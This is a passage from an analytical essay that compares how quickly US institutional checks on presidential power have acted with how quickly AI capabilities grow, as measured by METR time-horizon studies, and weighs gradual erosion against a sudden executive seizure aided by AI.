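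Their explanation resembles Weingast's. One clear break with democracy is easier to recognise than the sum of many small ones, and without a clear break opponents have nothing to rally around. Would-be autocrats therefore have good reason to move slowly. The most useful evidence is that none of Erdmann's complete collapses happened in a high-income country, while about half a dozen high-income democracies slid part of the way towards collapse. Rich democracies seem to be better protected from coups than from decay.

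These numbers do not measure how well checks work, though, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. If leaders have mostly given up on coups and now try to gain power gradually, decay would become more common even if checks stopped the same share of both. Failed coups also make the news, while a leader who quietly drops a plan to weaken the courts leaves little trace. The count of declines is also rough. In 17 of the 37 cases, the score fell by a single point. The count also includes the United States, which fell from 10 to 8 in the early 1850s, so Polity had given its top score to a country with more than three million slaves.

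The article's definition of decay also causes a problem when applied to the presidency. Huq and Ginsburg count a stronger executive as decay only if elections, speech and the rule of law all get substantially worse too, so they leave out the New Deal. The presidency that Schlesinger described could therefore grow for decades without appearing in their figures. This makes their findings more relevant to whether democracies survive than to whether presidents give power back.

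### How long the checks take

The checks have worked at very different speeds. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel seizure 55 days after Truman's order, while Nixon resigned almost 26 months after the Watergate break-in. Secrecy explains much of the difference, because Truman acted openly and Nixon's staff spent months on a cover-up. Nixon resigned less than ten months after he openly forced out the special prosecutor. But openness doesn't guarantee a quick answer, since Rebecca Slaughter waited 15 months to learn that her dismissal was lawful.

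AI can change a good deal in such periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

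| Period | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, order to ruling | 55 days | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Slaughter's dismissal to the ruling | 15 months | 4 | 18 times |
| Watergate, break-in to resignation | 26 months | 7 | 150 times |

At this rate, AI that could do one-hour tasks on the night of the Watergate break-in would have been doing tasks of about 150 hours, or almost a month of full-time work, by the time Nixon left office. A court as fast as the one in 1952 would be judging much the same technology the president had started with, but an investigation as slow as Watergate might produce findings about a system the government had since replaced several times.

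This does not mean that a president would become 150 times more powerful. The time horizon measures performance on mostly software tasks, and its 50% success rate is far too low for arresting governors or running an army. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

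The pace of doubling is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks and years affects the pace more. METR (2026) noted in January that its original tasks had shown a doubling about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. At that slower rate, the horizon would have doubled fewer than four times over the length of Watergate, growing 13-fold instead of 150-fold.

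Political work may also depend more on judgment than these tasks do. A plotter has to guess which generals will obey and how the public will react, and cannot check the answers beforehand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving on such open-ended work, so this weakness may not last. Even a model with excellent judgment would need access to weapons, money and official systems, and people could refuse to give it that access. The president's opponents could also use better models.

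A gradual change can be one made in small steps or one made over a long period, and in American history the two have usually gone together. AI could separate them by letting a president take many small steps in a few months. In the invented example, four steps of 3 units in four months would trigger a check whose reference moves only once a year, so moving faster could make the growth easier to notice. But if the check then takes 26 months to act, the president may have finished long before then. A court or an electorate would see such a process as sudden, even if it looked gradual to someone who followed it every day.

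### A gradual start and a sudden finish

A president could also combine the two routes, gaining power slowly and then making a sudden move that would have failed earlier. Roosevelt lost in the Supreme Court after dismissing a trade commissioner, and Trump won after doing much the same thing. Trump acted just as abruptly, but by then decades of narrower rulings and new appointments had changed what the Court would accept.

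Suppose, in the threshold example, that nobody can control a president whose power reaches 130. A president at 100 would need a jump of 30, which easily triggers the check. After five years of small steps, power stands at 115, and the remaining jump of 15 still triggers it. After seven years, the remaining jump is only 9, which does not. Before then, the outcome depends on whether the check still works once triggered, and the small steps may have weakened it. For example, a judge may recognize an illegal order as clearly as ever but find no official left who will enforce the ruling.

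Davidson's version of an executive coup follows this course. The army automates while the president ignores more and more limits. In Yeung's less dramatic example of preparation, a state passes a seemingly mild law that lets its legislature review how officials count ballots. Legislators might later use the law to reject a result they dislike.

The comparative evidence for such preparation is suggestive at best. Huq and Ginsburg list the eleven democracies that had lasted longest before they collapsed, and four of them (Venezuela, Sri Lanka, Gambia and Ecuador) also appear on their other list with an earlier decline. That share is high if only one country in eight ever has such a decline, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because many countries have never been democracies long enough to decline. In Venezuela and Ecuador, the "collapse" was more the end of a gradual process, in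 which one party consolidated its control, than a sudden event. Of the four, only Gambia's democracy ended in a coup, more than a decade after its score had slipped by one point.

Gradual erosion could also have the opposite effect, making a coup less likely. Huq and Ginsburg point out that an easy path away from democracy makes a hard one less attractive. A president who can get most of what he wants through emergencies, dismissals and AI systems that follow his preferences has less need to risk a coup. This may be true as long as he expects to stay in power. A president who is about to lose an election, or who faces prosecution afterwards, might still attempt a coup, and by then he would be better equipped to carry it out.

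Preparation also has to build power over the people a move depends on. Trump's control over the federal executive gave him little power over the officials who ran the 2026 elections. The military is more worrying because the president already commands it lawfully, and replacing some soldiers with AI would change how reliably it obeys without changing whose orders it follows.

These possibilities lead to different expectations about the next few years.

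| What is true | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden seizure is the main danger | One group gains AI far ahead of everyone else's, and military systems come to depend on one supplier or one person's orders | Rival developers stay close, and the armed forces spread their systems among them |
| Gradual growth is the main danger | Government AI takes over more decisions with few lawsuits or votes, and the next president keeps the powers it creates | Congress or the courts cut those powers back before a crisis forces them to |
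| Gradual growth prepares a seizure | The offices that a president weakens are ones that would have to stop a coup, such as military lawyers and auditors of AI systems | Open attempts keep failing even after years of such weakening |

Some of this evidence should arrive from January 2027, when the Democratic majorities will show whether they are willing to withhold money for military AI until the president accepts conditions on its use. A better test of gradual growth in presidential power will come when the presidency next changes parties. Trump's opponents object to many of his new powers, and a Democratic president could give up some of them by order. But only a law could stop the following president from taking them back.
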